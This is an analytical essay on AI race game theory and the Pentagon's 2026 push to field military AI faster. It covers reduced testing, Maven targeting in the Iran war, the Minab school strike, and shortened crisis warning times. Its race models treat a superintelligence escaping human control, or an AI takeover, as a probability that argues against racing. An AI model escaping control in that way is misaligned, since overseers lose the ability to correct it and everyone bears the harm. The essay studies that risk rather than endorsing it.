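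If A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.2 × 60, or 12, and two careful countries can each expect 70. If c is 5, a country that accelerates alone can expect 77, so both accelerate and each can expect only 65. If c is 20, a country that accelerates alone can expect 62, less than 70, so neither has a reason to accelerate first.

The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Abraham and colleagues leave the size of the risk open, while Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence is worth racing for must also think the risk is enormous. But governments will act on the risk they perceive, and Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same one. If they don't, one government that dismisses the danger can be enough to start the race. For example, if one government puts c at 5 and the other at 20, the first will accelerate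 whatever the other does, and the second, knowing this, will do best to accelerate too.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, expresses the boundary as a probability. Let W be the value of winning with a superintelligence that stays under control, D the loss if it escapes control, and q the chance that it escapes. If the rival pauses, building gains W with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q, so pausing is better once q exceeds W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, that threshold is 10 percent. According to the essay, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. A reader objected that people who expect superintelligence to save them from ageing may value winning far more highly. If W equals D, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

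The essay also points out that the threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. But the harm from losing still affects how sure a state needs to be that its rival will pause. Suppose that q is 20 percent, W is 1, D is 9, and each side has an even chance of winning if both race. If the harm from defeat is 1, a state should pause when it is more than 44 percent confident that its rival will pause too. If the harm is 9, the same as from losing control, it needs to be more than 80 percent confident. Fear of domination therefore makes trust much harder to establish, though it does not turn this trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

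Real governments can revise their choices, so Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose again in each round until one of them reaches AGI. A country can then punish a rival for accelerating by permanently accelerating too. This threat works best if both countries expect many more rounds and benefit more from steady development than from racing before AGI arrives. It is weaker if AGI seems close, because few rounds remain in which to punish the rival. Punishment also depends on detecting that the rival has sped up.

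*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its basic game, the United States and China would gain the most economic growth by cooperating, but they sabotage each other instead. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as do sudden "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds accumulating risks such as misuse and loss of control. The two RAND papers differ on whether repetition helps, but both find that cooperation is possible when the shared danger is large enough.

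### Racing to the precipice

These games mostly give a state two options, but a real programme can be more or less careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each team choose a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

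A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but every precaution it takes makes it easier to overtake. To win, the team behind must have a safety level lower than the leader's by slightly more than the leader's advantage in capability, which Armstrong and colleagues write as Δ. By winning it would get about s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. By letting the leader win it would get s(1 − e). It will therefore cut corners and overtake if

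s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

So the leader can take precautions only up to the level s = min(1, Δ/e), where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

If the leader in the top row chose a safety level of 0.3 instead of 0.2, its rival could win with a level just under 0.1. The rival would then have a success rate of nearly 10 percent, but it would accept those odds because at an enmity of 1 it sees no value in the leader's success. The leader knows this and stays at 0.2. In the middle row the teams are just as close, but the rival would get something from the leader's success and is less willing to take risks, so the leader can be more careful. In the bottom row the rival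 would have to give up so much safety to catch up that the leader can take every precaution.

The trailing team never wins in this model, but its willingness to take risks limits how safe the winner can be. Nobody has measured a real lead or a real state's enmity on the model's scales, so the percentages are useful only for comparing cases.

### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger when capabilities vary at random. The table below shows what their formulas give when enmity is 1 and each team's capability can be anything from 0 to 2.

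| What teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When teams know nothing about capabilities, extra rivals increase the danger because each team gives less weight to the risk from its own lack of precautions. That lack does damage only if the team wins, and it expects to win half the time with two teams but only a fifth of the time with five. When all teams know each other's capabilities, extra rivals make it more likely that one team is close behind the leader. The average gap between the top two teams is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

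Information raises the danger because it shows teams when cutting corners will help them win. If a team knows nothing about its position, each precaution it drops gives it only a small and uncertain gain in its chance of winning, whereas a team that knows it is just behind can see exactly how much safety to give up. A team that knows only that its own capability is low will also take more risks to compensate.

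However, extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that did not need to take risks. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. The danger of information also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. If luck played a larger part, a team would gain less by giving up a little safety to pass a close rival.

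In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, learning how close a rival is can make the race less safe, which complicates the case for openness. In a trust dilemma, a state needs to know whether its rival is keeping its promise, but an inspector sent to check may well also discover how close the rival is. An agreement would therefore be safer if its inspectors could confirm that nobody was training a forbidden system without learning how good everyone's permitted systems were.

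### Does a large lead buy time for safety?

The formula appears to support Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of an American lead on safety. With enmity fixed at 0.4, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 50 percent to zero. The formula also supports his worry about close races. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him as writing that a country a few months behind might stay behind for good, and that in a tight race the temptation to break out of any treaty would be too great.

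However, a lead that is large enough against one rival may be much too small against a more hostile one, so the plan works worst against the kind of enemy its supporters have in mind. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.4 still leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The leader could be completely safe only with a lead of 1, at which its rival could not catch up even by abandoning every precaution.

Enmity may also grow as the leader pulls ahead. Safety in this model depends on the lead divided by enmity, so if the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and enmity doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance of disaster stays at 50 percent. If the lead instead grows only to 0.3 while enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. Katzke and Futerman give a reason why enmity might rise with the lead. They quote Amodei's hope that democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and an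 "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the West's position after the Soviet collapse. A Chinese or Russian official who read that would have reason to think an American victory nearly as bad as a disaster.

The formula leaves out that a rival could steal the leader's work, which would shrink the lead, or attack the project. Katzke and Futerman argue that weak security lets the rival keep pace by spying, which erases the lead, while strong security gives it more reason to use force. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their argument, suggests that China might try limited strikes or cyberattacks on American data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

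They think a state could avoid this risk in only three situations. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race. It might keep its progress secret, but a project that needs huge data centres is very hard to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, but this would require a race so close that the leader had no time for safety.

That last argument is persuasive if superintelligence would let one state disarm another, but weaker if the advantage would be smaller, because a rival would then have less reason to risk a war. Either way, an existing lead is worth keeping, and in the model the leader uses all of it for safety. The formula gives much less support to a crash programme to enlarge the lead, especially if its sponsors announce that they want permanent superiority.

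### When better safety knowledge does not help

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper on races between states, finds that safety research can sometimes backfire, although it seems like something both sides of this argument could support.

In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. At each stage, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or, once it has learned enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most capable version is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that fully masters the technology can use it without risk, so it benefits from waiting if its rival does not win first.

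In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state is ahead. If the most capable version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can hold off deploying it. If the state that is behind catches up, they deploy the weaker version. But if researchers get the risk below about 17 percent, both states always deploy the most capable version they have. Each deployment is then safer, but the states take a risk they used to avoid, so the overall chance of disaster can go up. Where the model has several possible outcomes, Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous one, so this is the optimistic reading.

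This effect is called risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation*, a 2024 online post, suggests a possible example among AI companies. Training on human feedback makes models more reliable, which may make some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would. This is a conjecture, because nobody can observe what the companies would have released without the technique.

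Safety research can be worthwhile despite risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues find that once a technology is safe enough, any further improvement in safety lowers the total risk, and that states with high enmity reach this point sooner. Bitter rivals are likely to use the dangerous version anyway, so making it safer changes their behaviour less. Risk compensation is most worrying for weapons that governments currently avoid because they seem too dangerous.

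*Safety Not Guaranteed* also argues that the effect of a lead on safety depends on its size, the enmity between the states and the capability of the one behind. When enmity is moderate, or the state behind is weak, that state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. But a capable state that is somewhat behind a bitter enemy will use it despite the risk, and the danger to both falls if it draws level. Stafford and colleagues compare this state to a runner who can still win, but only by cutting a corner. Runners who are neck and neck have less need to cheat, and those far behind give up. On this account, a moderate American lead over a determined China could be more dangerous than either parity or a lead too big to challenge.

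### Finish lines, states and unreliable weapons

Most of these models have a single winner. Donald Trump stated this assumption in a remark that Rendall and colleagues quote: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It may be true of superintelligence, but competition over most of the military AI in use today has no end point. Where advantages are as short-lived as they have been in Ukraine, the difference between A and B in the model of Abraham and colleagues is small, so there is little to gain from rushing. But an army in that position runs one short race after another, and in each it is tempted again to skip a test.

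A disaster in these models hurts both rivals, which gives them a shared interest in avoiding it. But when a targeting system fails, it usually harms the soldiers who rely on it and the civilians near its targets. A government has its own reasons to protect its soldiers, even during a race, but its enemy has no reason to help. Civilian deaths may have few consequences for either side.

The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, but several American companies are competing with one another as well as with China. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the lead is the gap between the top two teams, even if both are in the same country, so a country could be far ahead of its rival while its two best companies were almost level. Those companies would presumably mind losing to each other less than two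 hostile states would. Even so, with a lead of 0.05 and an enmity of 0.2, the leader's safety level would be only 0.25, and the chance of disaster 75 percent. A national lead gives companies time for safety only if something stops them from racing each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. A government could do that by combining its companies in one national project, but this might also raise enmity abroad.

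Programmes can outlast the rivalry that justified them. Stafford and colleagues recall that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. The calculations were flawed, but some worry persisted until the first test in July 1945. Stafford and colleagues attribute the decision to use the technology partly to fear of a German bomb, but Germany had surrendered in May. In a model with two rational states, the leader would slow down once its competitor dropped out. The United States went ahead with the test. It was still at war with Japan and had spent years and a great deal of money on the project.

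The assumption that more safety always means less speed holds in some cases. President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that they could act even if they lost contact with Washington. Stafford and colleagues write that he knew this made it more likely that a subordinate's foolish act would start a nuclear war. But Abraham and colleagues point out that haste could also stall development by causing minor accidents and a public backlash. Governments can also set a minimum level of safety that they will not give up for speed. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), the risk thresholds that evaluators still apply to defence systems come from the nuclear arms race, when the United States was also trying to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. The paper objects to people now using a supposed AI race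 with China to justify abandoning those thresholds.

Making a weapon safer does not always make it less effective. If a drone's software mistakes its own side's trucks for the enemy's, fixing the fault makes the drone both safer and more effective. Stafford and colleagues allow for this to some extent, because in their model a state can deploy a weapon and find that a design flaw makes it useless in combat. A competitor therefore has reason to do some safety work however fierce the race. It has less reason to look for faults that would mainly harm others, such as one that lets criminals steal and reuse a cyberweapon, or one that makes a warning system mistake an exercise for an attack. A faster weapon can also pass every test of accuracy and still leave both sides less time to find out that an alarm is false.

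## How speed displaces testing inside armed forces

Armed forces have their own procedures for catching faults before a weapon hurts the wrong people. In the United States, a new military system normally goes through testing, a security authorisation and a legal review before troops use it, and some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. People who believe they are in a race tend to see the time this takes as a disadvantage, and the Pentagon officially adopted that view in January 2026.

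### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* as a memorandum dated 9 January. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's alert for defence contractors, describes the memorandum as one of three that the department issued that day to put AI, data and innovation on a wartime timetable.

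Hegseth tells the department's AI office to measure how quickly seven "pace-setting projects" deploy and revise their systems. One of the seven will use AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another aims to turn intelligence into weapons within hours. Project leaders must show senior officials their progress every month, and users must demonstrate a first version within six months. The office will also rank a longer list of AI projects by speed and impact. Later funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions.

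None of these measures counts errors, though the office could define "mission impact" to include them. Managers already have an incentive to cut testing short, because holding a system back for another month of tests will give them a poor monthly report, and faults that nobody looked for will not appear in it.

Hegseth also calls for a "wartime approach to blockers" and wants to eliminate blockers to data sharing, security authorisations, test and evaluation, contracting, hiring "and other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". This wording is ambiguous. He could mean that the department should remove whatever holds up testing, for instance by hiring more testers, but "other policies that inhibit" suggests that he sees testing itself as an obstacle. His speech at SpaceX three days later did not resolve this. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient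 AI Development*, the department's own account of the speech, quotes him as saying that the department now treats barriers to testing and authorisation as "operational risks" and is "blowing up these barriers".

The Pentagon's new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It cannot waive operational testing of major weapons programmes before full production, because federal law requires it. However, the Pentagon can buy software outside those programmes, and many of its other checks are internal policy, which the board can waive.

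The most quoted line of the strategy is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for whether a system does what its designers intend, but in a large bureaucracy it can also mean agreement between offices. If he meant the first, he was accepting weapons that might not work as intended, but if he meant the second, he was accepting only imperfect coordination between offices. He estimates neither risk, and he ranks them the same way for a program that drafts emails as for one that proposes targets.

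He also changed the official meaning of "responsible AI". According to Lopez, it now means truthful AI that the department uses securely and lawfully. The department's 2020 ethical principles had also included reliability and people's ability to trace, audit and switch off the systems.

### Buying, authorising and testing a system

A buyer has the most power to demand evidence of reliability before signing the contract. But Hegseth's primary criteria for buying AI models are that suppliers can deliver their newest model within 30 days of its public release and that the model passes a new test of "objectivity". Contracts must also permit "any lawful use", a term that soon led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Buyers can still ask for error rates as well. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies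 for Congress, urges agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones.

The next step is the authorisation to operate, a senior official's decision that a system is secure enough to run on a military network. Hegseth wants to speed this up through reciprocity, where one part of the department accepts another's authorisation instead of repeating the work. Reciprocity between similar networks can save months with little loss. But a unit that feeds the same software different data, or lets it take actions instead of only answering questions, faces risks that the first official may not have considered.

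Testing has two main stages. Developmental testers check whether a system meets its specification. Operational testers have ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions, preferably with someone playing the enemy, to find out whether it helps them. Congress created an independent office to oversee operational testing in 1983 because it doubted that the armed services would report frankly on weapons they wanted to buy. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

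The order halved the group that approves the services' test plans, watches the tests and reports the results to Congress. It did not halve the amount of testing, because the services carry out most tests themselves.

The 30-day rule for new models makes the testers' job harder. To be 95 percent sure that a system makes a serious mistake in fewer than one use in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials in a row without one. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has about a 5 percent chance of passing that many. For a limit of one in 100,000, they need about 300,000 trials. A new model may respond differently to the same input, so much of this evidence loses its value with each update. Testers can use computers to run thousands of trials on stored images overnight, but an exercise with real jamming, bad weather and tired soldiers takes longer to repeat.

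The old system also had flaws. *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies* (Jamison, 2025) reports that GAO found Pentagon policies fell short on four practices that leading companies use to develop complex products quickly: involving testers from the start, testing in repeated rounds, using detailed digital models of the product and continually collecting user feedback. GAO's 13 recommendations offer a way to go faster without testing less, but involving testers early requires having enough of them.

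### Legal review and Directive 3000.09

Military lawyers review each new weapon to check that it is not inherently indiscriminate and that no treaty bans it. They rely on test results. A lawyer who doesn't know how often a weapon mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle cannot say much about whether troops can aim the weapon at a lawful target. If testing shrinks, the legal review weakens, even if its rules stay the same. Hegseth does not mention the legal review in the January memorandum.

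He also does not mention Directive 3000.09, the department's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, which it revised in January 2023. The directive requires developers to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban the weapons or require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt from these reviews, such as those that protect a ship or base from incoming missiles while an operator supervises. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews but not the legal review. When engineers change a weapon's software, testers must check that its safety features still work.

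Two of Hegseth's orders could affect the directive. One lets the Barrier Removal Board waive non-statutory requirements, which would seem to include the directive because it is not a statute. The other tells the AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with his strategy. He does not say whether he meant either to apply to autonomous weapons.

The senior reviews also do not cover decision-support systems, because a person still makes the decision. This exclusion is sensible if the person has the time and knowledge to reject a bad proposal. If not, a decision-support system may differ little in practice from an autonomous weapon.

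### Operators and civilian-harm teams

Operators need training in how the software fails so that they can recognize and reject its bad proposals. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust its software. This way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

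Hegseth's strategy will give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models. He orders plans for hiring and developing AI talent, but he does not require operators to learn a system's limits before they use it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University argues in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) that troops must recognise when not to delegate a decision to a machine. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reaches much the same conclusion from the Iran war, which began seven weeks after Hegseth's memorandum.

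The last check before a strike is for possible harm to people near the target. Civilian-harm teams map the area, estimate who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Hegseth does not mention these teams in the strategy either, but the Pentagon had cut their staff before the war.

### What the auditors found

On 14 October 2026, GAO published a review of the Pentagon's oversight of AI. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the more than 300 AI projects under way. Vesti.ru's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские дроны*, a Russian state-media report on what appears to be the same review, describes some of the projects, including sensors that help a new infantry fighting vehicle track drones, target recognition for uncrewed naval craft,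 and AI agents for cyber operations.

GAO compared the projects with six principles from a 2021 Pentagon memorandum, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow them. But four of the ten officials told GAO that their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their system in the field.

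The three who did not know about monitoring are a better reason for concern than that last figure. Every weapon has risks, and a team that has identified one has at least looked for it. But a department that counts on learning from use has to keep monitoring a system after it enters service. Some of the projects were at an early stage, though, and a survey of ten selected projects cannot show how common these gaps are among the other 290 or more.

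Military Times reports that the oversight office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 steps in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to hire more people during a reorganisation that had placed the AI office under the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth also told the under secretary to set up the Barrier Removal Board, so one part of the Pentagon now has to both promote caution and remove obstacles.

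The strategy cannot explain all of this neglect. A council that coordinates responsible AI across the department stopped meeting in late 2024, before Hegseth took office, and resumed in August 2025. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had problems that more collaboration could have eased. The Pentagon accepted GAO's advice to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October.

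### Maven in the Iran war

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American planners relied on a decision-support tool called the Maven Smart System. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) traces it to a 2017 Pentagon project that helped analysts search drone video. The current version, whose main contractor is the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, other sensor data and intelligence reports. It helps staff find targets and offers commanders options for striking them.

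The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The monthly total averages more than 400 a day, which fits an estimate that Newsmax attributes to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Maven already had more than 20,000 military users by May 2025, before the January strategy, according to India TV's *How US military used AI to attack Iran*, which cites the Washington Post.

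Maven saved time partly by shortening the work of checking targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that staff in earlier wars could spend hours preparing proposed target lists and assessing whether each target served the operation's aims, but did much of this in minutes before the attack on Iran. As an illustration, if a proper check took one person two hours, a thousand targets would need 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour shifts. At five minutes each, they would need about ten shifts. Software can do some of the missing work, but only if someone has designed and tested it for that purpose.

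Speed did not bring victory either. O'Connor writes that nearly nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. Feldstein was criticizing the strategy more than the software, which former officials say largely worked as programmed, but his point still counts against Hegseth's claim that speed wins.

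### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* gives a toll of more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Its finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

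The reasons for the mistake are less certain. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported in July that the department had not released the results. Public knowledge of the reasons comes mostly from Bloomberg, whose reporters spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials who described a series of preventable failures.

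The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images showed walls separating it from the compound by about 2017, and bright paint and a football field the following year. Free Press Journal reports that an analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a different system from the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Planners used images about seven years old. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the order for an overwhelming opening assault left them less time to settle on targets. Zee News adds that nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the site.

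Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven, an AI system, to flag old or contradictory intelligence, but it is not clear that anyone had designed it to do so. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the tools said they had already found some anomalies.

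The leaked findings do not establish that Maven, or the language model inside it, picked out the school, and a Tomahawk flies to a location that planners have chosen. Other claims about AI's role go further than this evidence. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in March that a Ukrainian drone developer saw in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The officials describe people who trusted software to catch an old human error that they had too little time to catch themselves. If the officials are right, a proper test with outdated records could have revealed the misunderstanding before the war.

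### Are the standards too low?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that governments now hold military AI to weaker standards than other technology that can kill people when it fails. Engineers who build a nuclear reactor or an airliner must produce evidence that its risk stays within a limit set in advance. Aviation regulators, for example, want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Governments have not agreed on such limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West think that AI companies have filled the gap with looser tests and vaguer terms of their own. They think this undermines national security because an enemy can exploit an unreliable or insecure system.

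One objection is that troops use a weapon, unlike an airliner, against an enemy who is trying to make it fail, and that refusing to use it may also get them killed. The Pentagon's long-standing approach to system safety allows for this. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity and probability, and the greater the remaining risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it. A commander can therefore accept a risk that no airline could, but someone must first estimate it. Hegseth's general rule that slowness is the greater risk makes it easier to skip that step. Khlaaf and Myers West therefore need to show only that the Pentagon is accepting risks it hasn't measured, not that targeting software should be as safe as an airliner.

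### The case for fielding early

Delay can kill soldiers. In early 2005, when roadside bombs were killing many American troops in Iraq, Marine commanders asked for about 1,200 mine-resistant vehicles, but the Pentagon did not start buying them in large numbers until 2007. A safety review that delayed a good vehicle by two years would have done more harm than many design faults. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, makes a similar complaint about AI. He has stressed that the department long underused it, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. But the mine-resistant vehicles also support the case for testing, because the Pentagon kept blast-testing them during production.

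Supporters of early fielding also believe that armies learn faster from use than from trials, and the war in Ukraine gives them good evidence. Hegseth cited the war when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that he believes the war shows the need for a system built to adapt, more than the value of any one drone. The command should exist in about a year and is meant to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, writes that it is intended to combine and improve the military's drone operations. Each armed service will also set up its own command to contribute to it, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

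A preparatory project called Agincourt will bring operators together with entrepreneurs and move money and decisions closer to frontline units, so designers should hear about faults sooner. However, Congress made operational testing independent because organisations are poor judges of weapons they have promised to deliver, and a command that helps buy the drones it uses would have the same weakness.

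Field experience reveals some faults much better than others. A drone pilot whose aircraft loses its target knows within seconds, and an engineer may be able to fix the software that week. A false entry in a targeting database produces no such signal. The error in Minab was discovered after the missiles had landed, and Palantir built tools to look for similar errors only after that. If a mistaken strike hits a place that no journalist or investigator can reach, the army may never learn of its mistake.

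This suggests that some systems need more testing than others before use. An interceptor that shoots down attack drones over a trench can reasonably go into service early, since its failures are visible. Software that helps choose buildings to bomb should meet a higher standard first. Executive Gov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that GAO believes responsible practices help rapid adoption, which makes sense if troops are slow to use software they don't trust.

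### Human error and the missing figures

A fair judgement of military AI has to compare it with the people who would otherwise do the work, who also make terrible mistakes. In 1999 an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Intelligence officers had picked the wrong building, and the databases used to check for such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. No AI was involved, but the failure was much like the one in Minab.

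In 2024 Bloomberg published one of the few available comparisons of soldiers and Maven, using figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers recognised a tank correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. In snow Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. The software has changed since then, and soldiers who use it may do better than either would alone. But these figures measure only recognition. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 American raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. An American helicopter attacked it, killing two men and maiming a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but two men died because nobody knew who was inside.

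The comparison also has to include how much time people have for each target. A staff with Maven and two hours per target might make fewer mistakes than one with two hours and no software, while a staff with Maven and five minutes might make more. The total number of mistakes also depends on the number of strikes. If 1 percent of 13,000 targets were mistakes, that would be 130 mistakes. An army that used AI to halve its error rate but struck three times as many targets would make 50 percent more mistakes in total.

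The Pentagon has published almost none of the figures needed to tell whether AI has made strikes more harmful. Both it and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in Iran. Shabibi reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after American forces began using Maven there in December 2017, and that he found no evidence that the software reduced it. But the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia that year and was carrying out more of them, so the increase may have had other causes. The evidence that scrutiny has fallen is therefore much stronger than the evidence that AI has made strikes more harmful. Outside researchers can count the empty posts in an oversight office, but they cannot compare strikes with and without Maven while the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it.

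## How AI shortens crises and may widen wars

Before the Iran war, American planners shortened their own checks on targets. In a crisis between two well-armed states, each side can also shorten the other's checks, because a faster attacker leaves the defender less time to find out whether an alarm is real. A defender that expects to lose its forces in the first hour has a reason to act before it knows. Rendall and colleagues count this loss of time among the ways an AI race could make war more likely. The security dilemma applies here too, since a state that buys faster targeting software only to protect itself still leaves its rival less time to check.

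### How one side's speed costs the other time

Suppose States A and B keep mobile missile launchers within range of each other, and B's sensors indicate that A has begun preparing a strike. The numbers below are invented.

| | A relies on people | A automates |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses targets and approves the strike | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| A's missiles fly to B | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time from B's alarm to impact | 70 minutes | 15 minutes |
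| Time B's launchers need to leave their bases | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Time left for B to check the alarm | 58 minutes | 3 minutes |

B has changed nothing, yet its officers now have three minutes instead of 58. They could have compared radar with satellite data, woken a minister and telephoned A's government in 58 minutes, but they can do very little of this in three. B can accept that it may lose its launchers, or let software send them out at the first alarm. If A's software then misidentifies the moving launchers as an attack, it may recommend the strike that B was trying to escape. B could also let software fire the missiles instead of moving the launchers, which would leave A's officers with almost no time either.

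Missile warning systems have produced false alarms. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack because somebody had fed a training scenario into the live system. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, called it a false alarm, partly because he doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. The case does not prove that people judge better than machines, because a program that waited for radar to confirm the launches might have reached the same answer, but either would need time to check.

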